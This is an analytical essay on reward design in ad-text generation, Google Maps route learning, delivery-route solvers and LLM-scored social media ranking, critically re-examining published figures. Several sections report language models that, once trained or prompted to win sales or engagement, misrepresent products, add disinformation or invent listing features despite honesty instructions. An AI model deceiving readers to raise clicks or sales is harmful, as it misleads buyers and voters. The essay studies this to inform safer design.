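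Others besides Meta optimise text for clicks. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), the objective is the margin by which a generated advert's click-through rate exceeds that of the human-written one. In his talk to marketing researchers, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) calls fine-tuning on A/B test results the "standard solution" for aligning a language model with engagement.

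### Language models trained to win over an audience

If text that attracts people tends to be less accurate, a company could make its adverts less truthful without intending to. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to stay true to the source.

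For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote competing versions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty audience members, who gave their thoughts and chose a favourite. In one training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the writer on the majority's choice. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They then tested the writers on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o flag harmful content. After training with text feedback, the shares of flagged texts were:

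| Texts flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

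Nine of the ten comparisons show an increase, including one product pitch that added a "silicone" case that was not in the description. "Disinformation" here counts only figures that do not appear in the source text. The test flagged a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the model took from elsewhere.

The trade-off between performance and honesty is less consistent than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that Llama's pitches won 56.3% of choices against the untrained model's after training with the first method. The 14.0% is a rise from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27 with the second. El and Zou ran the misrepresentation check three times, and in two of those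 runs the rates before and after training were identical. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method, and the increase in disinformation is much too large to be explained by variation between checks, but Llama's disinformation fell under the same training.

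The simulated audience is another limitation. Its characters came from a dataset of fictional biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead. Misrepresentation and populism still rose for both models under both methods, although three of the four increases in misrepresentation were smaller than the spread between repeated checks. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Simulated customers also cannot return a disappointing product, and El and Zou accept that real users might use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications.

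One trained model was also tested on people, who compared pitches for 49 products. They favoured the trained model in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% in simulation. This supports using simulated audiences to predict what persuades people. But participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test does not show that they preferred the misleading pitches.

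Better evidence from real audiences comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. They trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidates. In open models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a good reason to measure accuracy in a system that learns from people's reactions, though a nine-minute political conversation is very different from a line of ad copy, and the result doesn't show that AdLlama's adverts are false.

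### Adding quality and compliance to the reward

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has built some of these checks into training. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes adverts for search results. Its main reward is the predicted chance that someone shown the advert will click and then convert, meaning buy or take another action the advertiser wants. Other rewards cover length and format, variety, and semantic quality, the team's term for relevance to the search, factual correctness, and avoidance of exaggerated or misleading claims.

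Wang and colleagues write the problem as maximising conversions subject to minimum standards of quality and diversity. In practice they combine these goals into one score, which is easier to train on but enforces the standards less strictly, since a large gain in predicted conversions can make up for a loss of quality. They also apply some penalties to individual tokens, so that training lowers the probability of a blacklisted word rather than that of the whole advert.

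They added the rewards one at a time and recorded the results after 150 training steps:

| Rewards used | Predicted conversion | Semantic quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| + conversion | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
| + diversity | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.894 |
| + semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Same rewards, some per token | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

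Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but semantic quality fell by a quarter. This is an industrial counterpart to El and Zou's result, although the quality score does not distinguish false claims from irrelevant ones. Restoring quality and variety then reduced predicted conversions by more than half, a loss that a company measuring only conversions would have no reason to accept.

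In live use, the full system still raised conversions per advert shown by 9.19% over Baidu's older production model, compared with 5.25% for a model trained only to imitate good adverts. The company's automated risk-control system passed 94% of the full system's texts, up from 73% for the older model and 83% for the imitation model. These pass rates depend on what the risk-control system can detect.

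One published example is an advert for people searching for how to correct myopia. The previous version offered parents a method to try at home for 15 minutes a day. RELATE's version replaces that dubious promise with an explanation that moderate myopia needs individual optical correction, but its title is "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". The new text is arguably more accurate, and it also puts more pressure on parents.

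### Whether the added terms change the aim

Suppose a calm advert and an alarming advert for an eye clinic both pass the compliance check. The compliance reward scores them equally, so the conversion reward makes training favour whichever sells more. The check rules out some adverts but doesn't change what training rewards among the rest. In that sense it is a filter, even though it operates during training.

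*R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system for repairing rejected video adverts that is almost purely a filter. It rewards a rewrite for passing the platform's own violation detector, and gives it full marks for coherence when it swaps forbidden terms for compliant synonyms and keeps the marketing message intact. The repaired advert may still mislead if the original message did. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea as the text is written, with one model steering the writer towards engaging headlines and another steering it away from clickbait.

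RELATE takes somewhat more account of the reader, because its relevance reward favours adverts that address what she searched for, which is part of what she wants. Purchases are also better evidence of value than clicks, since people spend money on them. But a purchase counts as a conversion even if the customer believed a false claim, and the reward doesn't measure whether she was glad she bought the product. RELATE maximises the advertiser's aim and treats the reader's interests mostly as limits on it.

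Advertising arguably needs only a reliable filter against deception. Readers know that an advert takes the seller's side, and US consumer law forbids deceptive practices without requiring sellers to promote the buyer's interests. But a filter that reads only the text is hard to make reliable, because it often cannot verify claims such as that a jacket is waterproof.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried changing the payoff instead. In their simulated marketplace, language models wrote listings for competing merchants, and under competitive pressure 63–80% of the features they added were invented, despite an instruction to be honest. The platform could see only complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round it lowered a seller's reputation, and with it her sales, by

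penalty = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c the overall severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that an honest seller would get by mistake. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, whose buyers check claims less. At the study's values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a complaint rate of 0.06 costs nothing. A rate of 0.175 costs 0.28c at a reputation of 0.5, and 0.46c at a reputation of 1.

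Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when a note, shown after their reputation fell, prompted them to reconsider what might have caused the fall. The share of invented features then dropped by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most. The models were prompted but not trained further, so the experiment does not show what a complaint penalty would do inside AdLlama's reward. Adding such a penalty is feasible, since X's feed already subtracts points for predicted reports, and it would lower an advert's score for harming readers even if the advert sells well.

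A complaint penalty works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the protection failed when the two rates were close. This is a particular risk with claims such as "organic" or "clinically tested", because most buyers never find out when they are false.

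## Google Maps: learning drivers' preferences from the routes they take

Kuaishou and Meta chose what to reward and trained a model to get more of it, whereas Google's route-planning researchers tried to learn the reward from drivers. The researchers assumed that drivers already trade travel time against distance, hills, safety and road conditions, and looked for those trade-offs in the routes people drove. Inferring what people value from their observed choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem in 1964, long before chat models existed. RLHF also learns a reward from people, but from their explicit judgments.

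*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) was the largest published real-world study of the method when it came out. It treats the road map as a network in which each road segment is a state and each permitted turn onto another segment is an action. Every move has a reward of zero or less, so rewards act as penalties, and the trip ends at the destination. The method infers these rewards from the map and the trips drivers took.

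### From trips to rewards

A route's total reward R is the sum of the rewards along it. The standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that drivers usually take good routes but sometimes take worse ones:

P(route) = exp( R(route) ) / sum of exp(R) over all possible routes

With only two routes, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a main road takes 12 minutes and a farm track takes 10, and the model starts with a reward of −1 per minute. It predicts that 12% of drivers will take the main road. If 70% actually do, training adjusts the two rewards until the prediction is also 70%, which happens when the main road's reward is 0.85 higher than the track's. The drivers are behaving as if the track took nearly three minutes longer than it does.

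On a real map, training compares how often drivers used each segment with how often the model predicted they would. It raises the rewards of segments that drivers used more than predicted and lowers the rewards of those they used less. The model can calculate rewards from features such as predicted travel time, surface, speed limit and road type, so data from one farm track also affects the rewards of similar tracks elsewhere.

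Many sets of rewards could explain the same trips, and the maximum entropy assumption is one way to choose among them. The result is therefore more reliable as a description of how drivers behave than as an explanation of why they behave that way.

After training, Google can calculate each segment's reward once, store it, and use a fast search to find the highest-scoring route for any request. RLHF has to train a second model to maximize the learned reward, but here an ordinary route search can do it. The search could still exploit errors in the reward by choosing routes through segments whose rewards are too high. Where there are enough trips, training corrects these errors by lowering the reward of segments where the model predicts more drivers than the logs show.

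### Planning ten segments ahead

Adding up all possible routes takes a lot of computation on a map with about 200 million segments. The exact method works backwards from each destination and combines the alternatives step by step. Another method needs much less computation. It finds the single best route under the current rewards and treats it as the driver's predicted choice, but it works poorly with the noise in real trips.

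Google's algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, uses the slower, exact method for the next H road segments, giving every alternative a probability. Beyond that, it uses the faster method, which assumes the driver takes the best route to the destination. Setting H to zero leaves only the faster method, and an unlimited H leaves only the exact one. With H = 10, training was 70% faster than with the standard exact method, and accuracy was the highest of any horizon tried. The researchers suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, weighing the nearby options and approximating the rest.

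The new algorithm was only slightly more accurate, though. In nine test cities, its top route matched the driver's exactly on 50.30% of car trips, compared with 50.07% for the exact method with the same kind of reward model. The compromise's main benefit was that it saved computing time, and the final worldwide model still needed the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines.

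### What the accuracy gains measure

The researchers trained on 110 million trips and kept 10 million for validation. Their main baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 0.428 to 0.496, which they report as a 15.9% improvement. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, the improvement was 24.1%, measured only in the test cities because worldwide data did not exist.

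An exact match is a demanding standard because the average car trip covers about 100 segments and one different turn counts as a failure. The average overlap between the suggested and actual routes rose less, from 0.691 to 0.721.

The results from the test cities show where the improvement came from. The last four rows use Google's new algorithm with different kinds of reward:

| How the system scores a route | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
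|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time + hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for every segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network + separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Learning drivers' general tastes, such as a dislike of poor surfaces, helped somewhat. Giving every road segment its own adjustment helped much more, so much of what the model learned was about particular roads. Some of that reflects local preference, and the researchers found that some of it reflects mistakes in the map.

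These gains measure how closely the suggested routes matched the ones drivers took, although the paper calls them improvements in "route quality". The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and a driver who follows the app's directions produces a trip that agrees with the app. The data therefore partly reflect what earlier versions of Google Maps recommended, much as a recommender's logs reflect what it showed users. Trips in which drivers ignored the directions are more informative, but the paper doesn't separate them out. It also doesn't report a live test of whether drivers arrived sooner or liked their routes better.

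### The gate in Nottingham

The model's roughly 360 million separate adjustments worldwide are also easy to inspect. The researchers looked up the largest ones in a region and checked those places on the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a segment as private property because of a gate that is never closed, so the old routing sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Enough people drove through the gateway anyway for the model to learn a large positive adjustment, which cancelled the error. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road with flexible posts on it as drivable, and the model learned a large negative adjustment.

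These numbers are easier to interpret than most of what interpretability researchers study, because each belongs to a known piece of road. A feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model has to be labelled before researchers can discuss it. Here, an engineer can visit the place, correct the map and remove the adjustment. The neural network's contribution is harder to interpret, but the engineer can still see its total effect on any segment.

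You can't tell from the number why people drive there. If residents had put up the Nottingham gate to keep out through traffic and drivers had ignored it, the model would have learned the same positive adjustment. Another of the researchers' examples, in Syracuse, is less clear-cut because the road there is sometimes closed, and a single stored number can't be right both when it is open and when it is closed. The method is good at finding places where drivers' routes conflict with the map, and a person then has to decide which is right.

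### What the trips leave out

The reward is learned from drivers' choices, so it covers only what matters to the person driving. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists others affected by the route: residents exposed to the noise and pollution, parents of children at a school on the way, and local authorities that have to repair roads not built for so much traffic.

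Other drivers also bear costs. An example by the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, from 1968, shows that this can leave everyone worse off, including the people whose preferences the model learned. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. With T drivers on them, the roads take:

- Start to A: T/100 minutes
- A to End: 45 minutes
- Start to B: 45 minutes
- B to End: T/100 minutes

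The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 use that route, the trip takes 4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes. Nobody has a reason to go back, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

Inverse reinforcement learning on these trips would correctly find that every driver prefers to take the link. A route planner that used this result could match every trip exactly while everyone lost 15 minutes. The trips contain no sign that drivers would rather have the link closed, since no single driver can choose to close it.

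A planner that controlled all 4,000 cars could do slightly better than closing the link. It would send 500 drivers over the link, who would take 45 minutes each, and split the other 3,500 between the old routes, where they would take 67.5 minutes each, for an overall average of 64.7 minutes. But any one of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by ignoring the instructions, so an app that gave them would not be serving that driver's preference as revealed by the trips.

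Changing how the reward is learned helps with only part of this problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 714 segments of Shanghai's road network and gives fuel consumption, comfort and travel time separate rewards. This shows an agent's concern for sustainability, which a single combined reward would hide. But the concern is still the traveller's own, so fuel consumption gets no weight if the traveller ignores it.

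Trips also depend on which options people know about. In *Navigating Change*, Jerch, La Nauze and Peng studied 128 public transport systems as Google Maps added live tracking of their services. Three years later, ridership per person was 14% higher, and survey data showed commuters moving away from cars. From the routes those people used to drive, a model could have learned which roads they preferred, but not that they would take a bus if they knew when it was coming.

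### Measured effects on congestion and side streets

The price of anarchy is the ratio of self-interested drivers' average travel time to the best achievable average. In the Braess example it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reported that researchers suspected navigation apps were raising this ratio on real roads but had not proved it. One of them, Alexandre Bayen, called the effect on whole traffic systems "an open problem".

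Much of the later evidence comes from simulations. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Arora, Li and colleagues at Google simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users save 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. These are averages for users in light pandemic traffic, so they don't show how the app affects everyone else.

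*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) found that drivers changing route in response to traffic caused new congestion on local roads in a simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area's morning peak. These roads made up 110 of the 440 kilometres of congested road.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite pattern for Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services and varied the share of simulated drivers who followed them. When every driver followed the directions, traffic used up to 14% fewer road segments than when none did, and it shifted towards major roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on high-capacity roads rose from 18% to 36%.

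The two results may be compatible. Cornacchia and colleagues asked for routes based on typical traffic, so their simulated cars did not react to jams as they formed, and reacting to jams is what sends people down side streets. The effects also varied by city. In heavy traffic, Google Maps and TomTom cut Milan's emissions by 19–22% at full use, while in Rome, Google Maps eventually raised them by 2.2% and Bing Maps by 9.1%. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for fuel, followed much the same trends as the other services, so giving each car a greener route did not reliably lower the city's emissions.

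Traffic counts support the complaint about side streets less than they first seemed to. Metz (2022), in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, noted that official figures showed traffic on Britain's minor roads rising by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads. He considered other explanations, such as delivery vans, found them too small, and concluded that navigation apps were the most likely main cause. Later that year, as TransportXtra's *Curiosity, honesty and a willingness to change your mind* recounts, the government revised the minor-road rise to just under 10%, less than the growth on major roads. The revision removed most of the increase Metz had set out to explain. The Department for Transport put minor-road traffic at 117.5 billion vehicle miles in the year to June 2025, well below the 136 billion in Metz's figures for 2019.

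Traffic can increase on particular streets even when the national total stays flat. In a survey by the charity IAM RoadSmart, reported in Road Safety GB's *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads* (2026), 42% of drivers said a sat-nav had rerouted them onto country lanes mid-journey in the past year. The survey does not show how much traffic these diversions add to any one lane.

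### A cost that engineers added

The best evidence on whether an app could take other road users into account comes from a live Google experiment in ten US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, the team chose about 100 regularly congested road segments and penalized them in the route planner, so the app preferred alternatives with similar travel times and road types. Fewer than 2% of trips got different directions.

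An ordinary A/B test would have put both groups on the same roads, so the team switched the whole city between the old and new planners on alternating days for six months and compared the results. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at peak times. People who didn't use the app also benefited.

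The average gains are small, but the intervention was small too, and some roads took on more traffic. In Atlanta, traffic moved from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Requiring alternative routes to use similar types of road probably kept most diverted traffic off residential streets, but Arora and Kreidieh report no results for noise, safety or residents' opinions.

Engineers chose the segments and added the penalties to speed up traffic as a whole, rather than learning them from drivers' preferences. This is the same kind of intervention as changing the weight on replies in a social media feed. It also means that a few drivers give something up for the others. A news item on the experiment was headlined *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), although the alternative routes were meant to take a similar amount of time.

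Governments could require such costs, but France's attempt to influence navigation apps did not last. An August 2022 decree required them to show each trip's environmental impact and to offer a motorway route driven 20 km/h slower (Pujol, 2026, *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*). The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decree a year later at the request of Coyote, a maker of driving aids.

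### Preference training for delivery routes

Researchers still study travellers' choices this way, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews inverse reinforcement learning for both routes and daily activities. Other routing research applies the preference training used for chat models to problems such as planning a van's deliveries, although "preference" no longer has its usual meaning there.

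A neural solver builds a delivery route one stop at a time, much as a language model writes one token at a time. In preference training, the solver generates several routes for the same stops, and a program measures their lengths. The shorter route in each pair is marked as preferred, and the solver is trained on these pairs much as in DPO. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) applies this approach to routing and other problems, and *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) uses it to train one solver for several kinds of vehicle routing.

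One reason to turn exact distances into wins and losses is that a good solver's routes differ very little in length, which leaves a weak training signal, while a comparison still produces a clear winner. But comparisons also discard information, since a 41 km route gets the same credit for beating a 43 km route as for beating a 41.2 km one. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) therefore uses the size of the gap as well. Its problems are harder than ordinary delivery rounds because the solver also chooses which stops to make within a fixed budget, like a courier who can't reach every customer in one shift.

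No person judges these routes because a program can measure their distance exactly. The training procedure has transferred completely, but it solves a different problem from the one RLHF was designed for. If a route that passes a primary school twice is 100 metres shorter than one that avoids the school, it scores higher unless somebody has included the school in the objective.

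## Social media feeds ranked by written criteria

Language models have made it much easier to add a neglected value to a ranking score when the items are text. A designer can describe a quality she wants in posts, such as empathy, have a language model score every post against the description, and use the scores to move posts up or down. She no longer needs a new labelled dataset and classifier for each value, as recommender engineers typically did in 2021.

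A written criterion of this kind is the closest thing a feed has to a constitution. Training a chat model on a constitution changes the model itself, which then writes answers without anyone checking each one against the text. A feed's criteria, however, don't change the recommender's weights or internal features. The recommender still predicts clicks and replies, and a separate model scores the posts it has fetched. If the operator turns off the scoring model, the feed goes back to its earlier ranking.

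A separate judge is easier to correct. An engineer can rewrite a criterion and see the new order the same day, and can look up the score that lowered a particular post in the feed. But the judge can only rank posts people have already written, and it usually scores them one at a time, so the scores don't reflect the posts' combined effect.

One long-standing criterion, used in bridging-based ranking, is whether a post appeals to groups who normally disagree. X's Community Notes applies this approach to the notes that users add to misleading posts, using ratings from real people. A language model can estimate the ratings instead. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, and the lower rating became the post's bridging score. A post rated 3 and 4 therefore ranks above one rated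 5 and 2.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest field test of written ranking criteria so far, compared five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. Academic judges chose three through a competition, and the team added two. The 9,386 participants installed a Chrome extension that intercepted the posts a platform was about to show, usually the first 50, and sent their text to the team's server to be reordered. Adverts stayed where they were. The server took half a second to reply for everyone, including the control group, so slower loading could not explain any difference between groups.

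The main outcome was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. The index measuring it combined a 0–100 "feeling thermometer" with questions about having friends in each party. The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. A star marks p < 0.05.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Polarisation | User experience |
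|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with bridging ones | −0.011 | −0.010 |
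| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |

The two rankers with "Bridging" in their names used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw wrote definitions of qualities such as compassion and curiosity, had people rate online comments, and trained a language model on the ratings. Uprank Bridging sorted posts by their average score on six such qualities. The version that also demoted toxic posts used

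score = bridging − ½ · persuasion − ½ · toxicity

where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, among others, and "toxicity" covers insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a well-argued but furious post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, and a mild personal story scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the furious post first. Under the longer formula it gets 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, while the story gets 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 and moves ahead.

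A classifier may not measure what its written definition describes. Jigsaw defined nuance as including several points of view to give a full picture. In tests, the nuance classifier ranked a nuanced comment above one without nuance 88% of the time. But in the experiment it responded mostly to comment length, so the team dropped it. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive posts.

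Challenging Stereotypes was closer in form to a constitution. GPT-4o received a long prompt with examples of what counted as surprising, such as Texas producing more solar power than California, and what did not, such as a Republican calling for lower taxes. GPT-4o also had to judge whether each post was outrage bait, conspiratorial, pessimistic or frivolous, and the team set the cut-offs after labelling posts by hand. GPT-4o assessed posts from selected sources in advance, because the server had to rearrange each feed within half a second.

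### What changed after the feeds did

Across all five rankers, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The thermometer gap between the parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues describe this as reversing about two and a half years of growth, since the gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run. That comparison makes a small and uncertain change sound bigger than it is. The 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to a negligible rise, so the narrowing, unlike the fall in the index, is not statistically significant on its own.

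The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance and reports no correction for testing that many. If none of the rankers had any effect, at least one of ten independent outcomes would still show a result this strong about one time in five. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and an earlier experiment on X had a result in that direction too.

The statistical evidence that people had a slightly worse experience is stronger. An index of whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world fell by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01). Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the drop. Both added posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, and news about the other party may be unpleasant to read. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing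 Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, also mentions that the team had no real cycle of user testing before launch.

The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, the ranker designed to inform people, did not improve users' scores on a quiz about recent headlines. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

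These results provide less evidence about written criteria than the number of rankers suggests. "Add News" had the largest effect on polarisation, but it selected outlets that two rating services considered reliable and matched their posts to each reader's interests, rather than scoring posts against a description of a value. Of the four rankers that did score posts this way, only "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had a significant effect by itself. The two that relied on prompted language models had smaller effects, although the experiment was too small to show that any ranker was better than another.

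### Attrition, desktops and pooling

About 255,000 people started the screening survey, and about 17,000 installed the extension. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week, of whom 3,739 answered the last survey. Completion rates were almost the same in the treatment and control groups, so dropouts probably did not create the difference between them. The one-week rule could not have removed people who disliked their new feed, because the rankers started at least two weeks after sign-up. The losses matter more for how widely the results apply. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer and be willing to install an unfamiliar extension, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way.

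The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Someone in the treatment group might therefore see a rearranged feed on a laptop and the platform's normal one on a phone. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect this to have weakened the effect on polarisation. It also makes the figures for time spent harder to interpret, since a participant who switched from using Facebook on a laptop to using it on a phone would appear to have stopped using it.

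The team had planned from the start to pool the results from the five rankers. Pooling shows more clearly whether informed researchers can reduce polarisation by changing a feed, but it doesn't identify a ranker that a platform should adopt. "Six months" also overstates how long three of the five ran. The two Jigsaw-based rankers started on 6 September, while the others started in early October and did not reach Facebook until 21 October. The last survey was in mid-January.

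Pooling causes a more serious problem for the results on time spent. The headline figures are falls of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.32 on X. The estimates for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone match these to within a thousandth of a minute on each platform. A simple average of all five rankers' estimates gives −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Stray and colleagues do not explain the match. A likely cause is their statistical model, which compares people whose treatment started on the same date. The control group's assigned start dates mostly match those of the two Jigsaw-based rankers, so the other three may have contributed almost nothing to the headline figures. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging-based ranking as its inventors describe it, reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

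### A shorter test with eight criteria

The earlier experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), used a single, more narrowly political set of eight criteria. These came from research on threats to democracy and included partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed. Posts that expressed four or more made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

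The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, three of normal use and seven of treatment, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment the extension pushed the flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment the extension added flagged posts, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

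The opposite treatments had opposite effects, which is good evidence that these posts affect how people feel about the other party. In surveys placed in the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when the posts were gone, although the difference had faded by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, reposts or likes, but a week-long study of this size could easily miss a change that would matter to a platform.

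Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' study, but the measures differ. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and the other. Part of that change came from participants feeling cooler towards their own side. Both studies found larger effects than Meta's 2020 election experiments, which altered feeds in other ways and did not reduce polarisation.

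### Letting users write the request

In both experiments, researchers chose the values. Alexandria, discussed as related work in *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), instead lets users choose from a library of values such as "cheerful", "knowledge" and "tradition", and a language model reorders their feed to match. Carroll and colleagues wanted people to be able to write any request, and for that request to affect which items the system fetches as well as their order. If all fifty fetched posts are about football, reordering them won't help someone who asked for gardening.

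Their formula adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

score = engagement score + w · v(user, item, request)

Here v is how well the item suits this user's request, and w is how much weight the request gets. Getting v from a language model would take one query per item, which is impossible with billions of items. Carroll and colleagues therefore had a language model score a sample and trained a model that needs much less compute to imitate it, a technique called distillation. One language model invented film requests for users in MovieLens, a public dataset of ratings. Another scored how well randomly chosen films matched those requests, which produced 220,000 examples.

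The low-compute model turns the request and each film into lists of numbers, and v is approximately their dot product, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If the first number represents funny and the second represents mean, a request for films that are funny but not mean might become (0.9, −0.5). A gentle comedy with the numbers (0.8, 0.1) then gets 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67, and a cruel one with (0.9, 0.9) gets 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. Real lists are much longer, and their positions don't have such clear meanings. The system can calculate every film's numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one run of the language model and some simple arithmetic.

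In a simulated test, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's recommendations resemble the other's. They first applied the best genre and decade filters they could find. A language model then wrote up to three rounds of requests, which reduced the remaining distance by 30% to 45%. This shows that written requests can bring recommendations closer to a target than filters alone can, at least for well-known films that probably appeared in the language models' training data.

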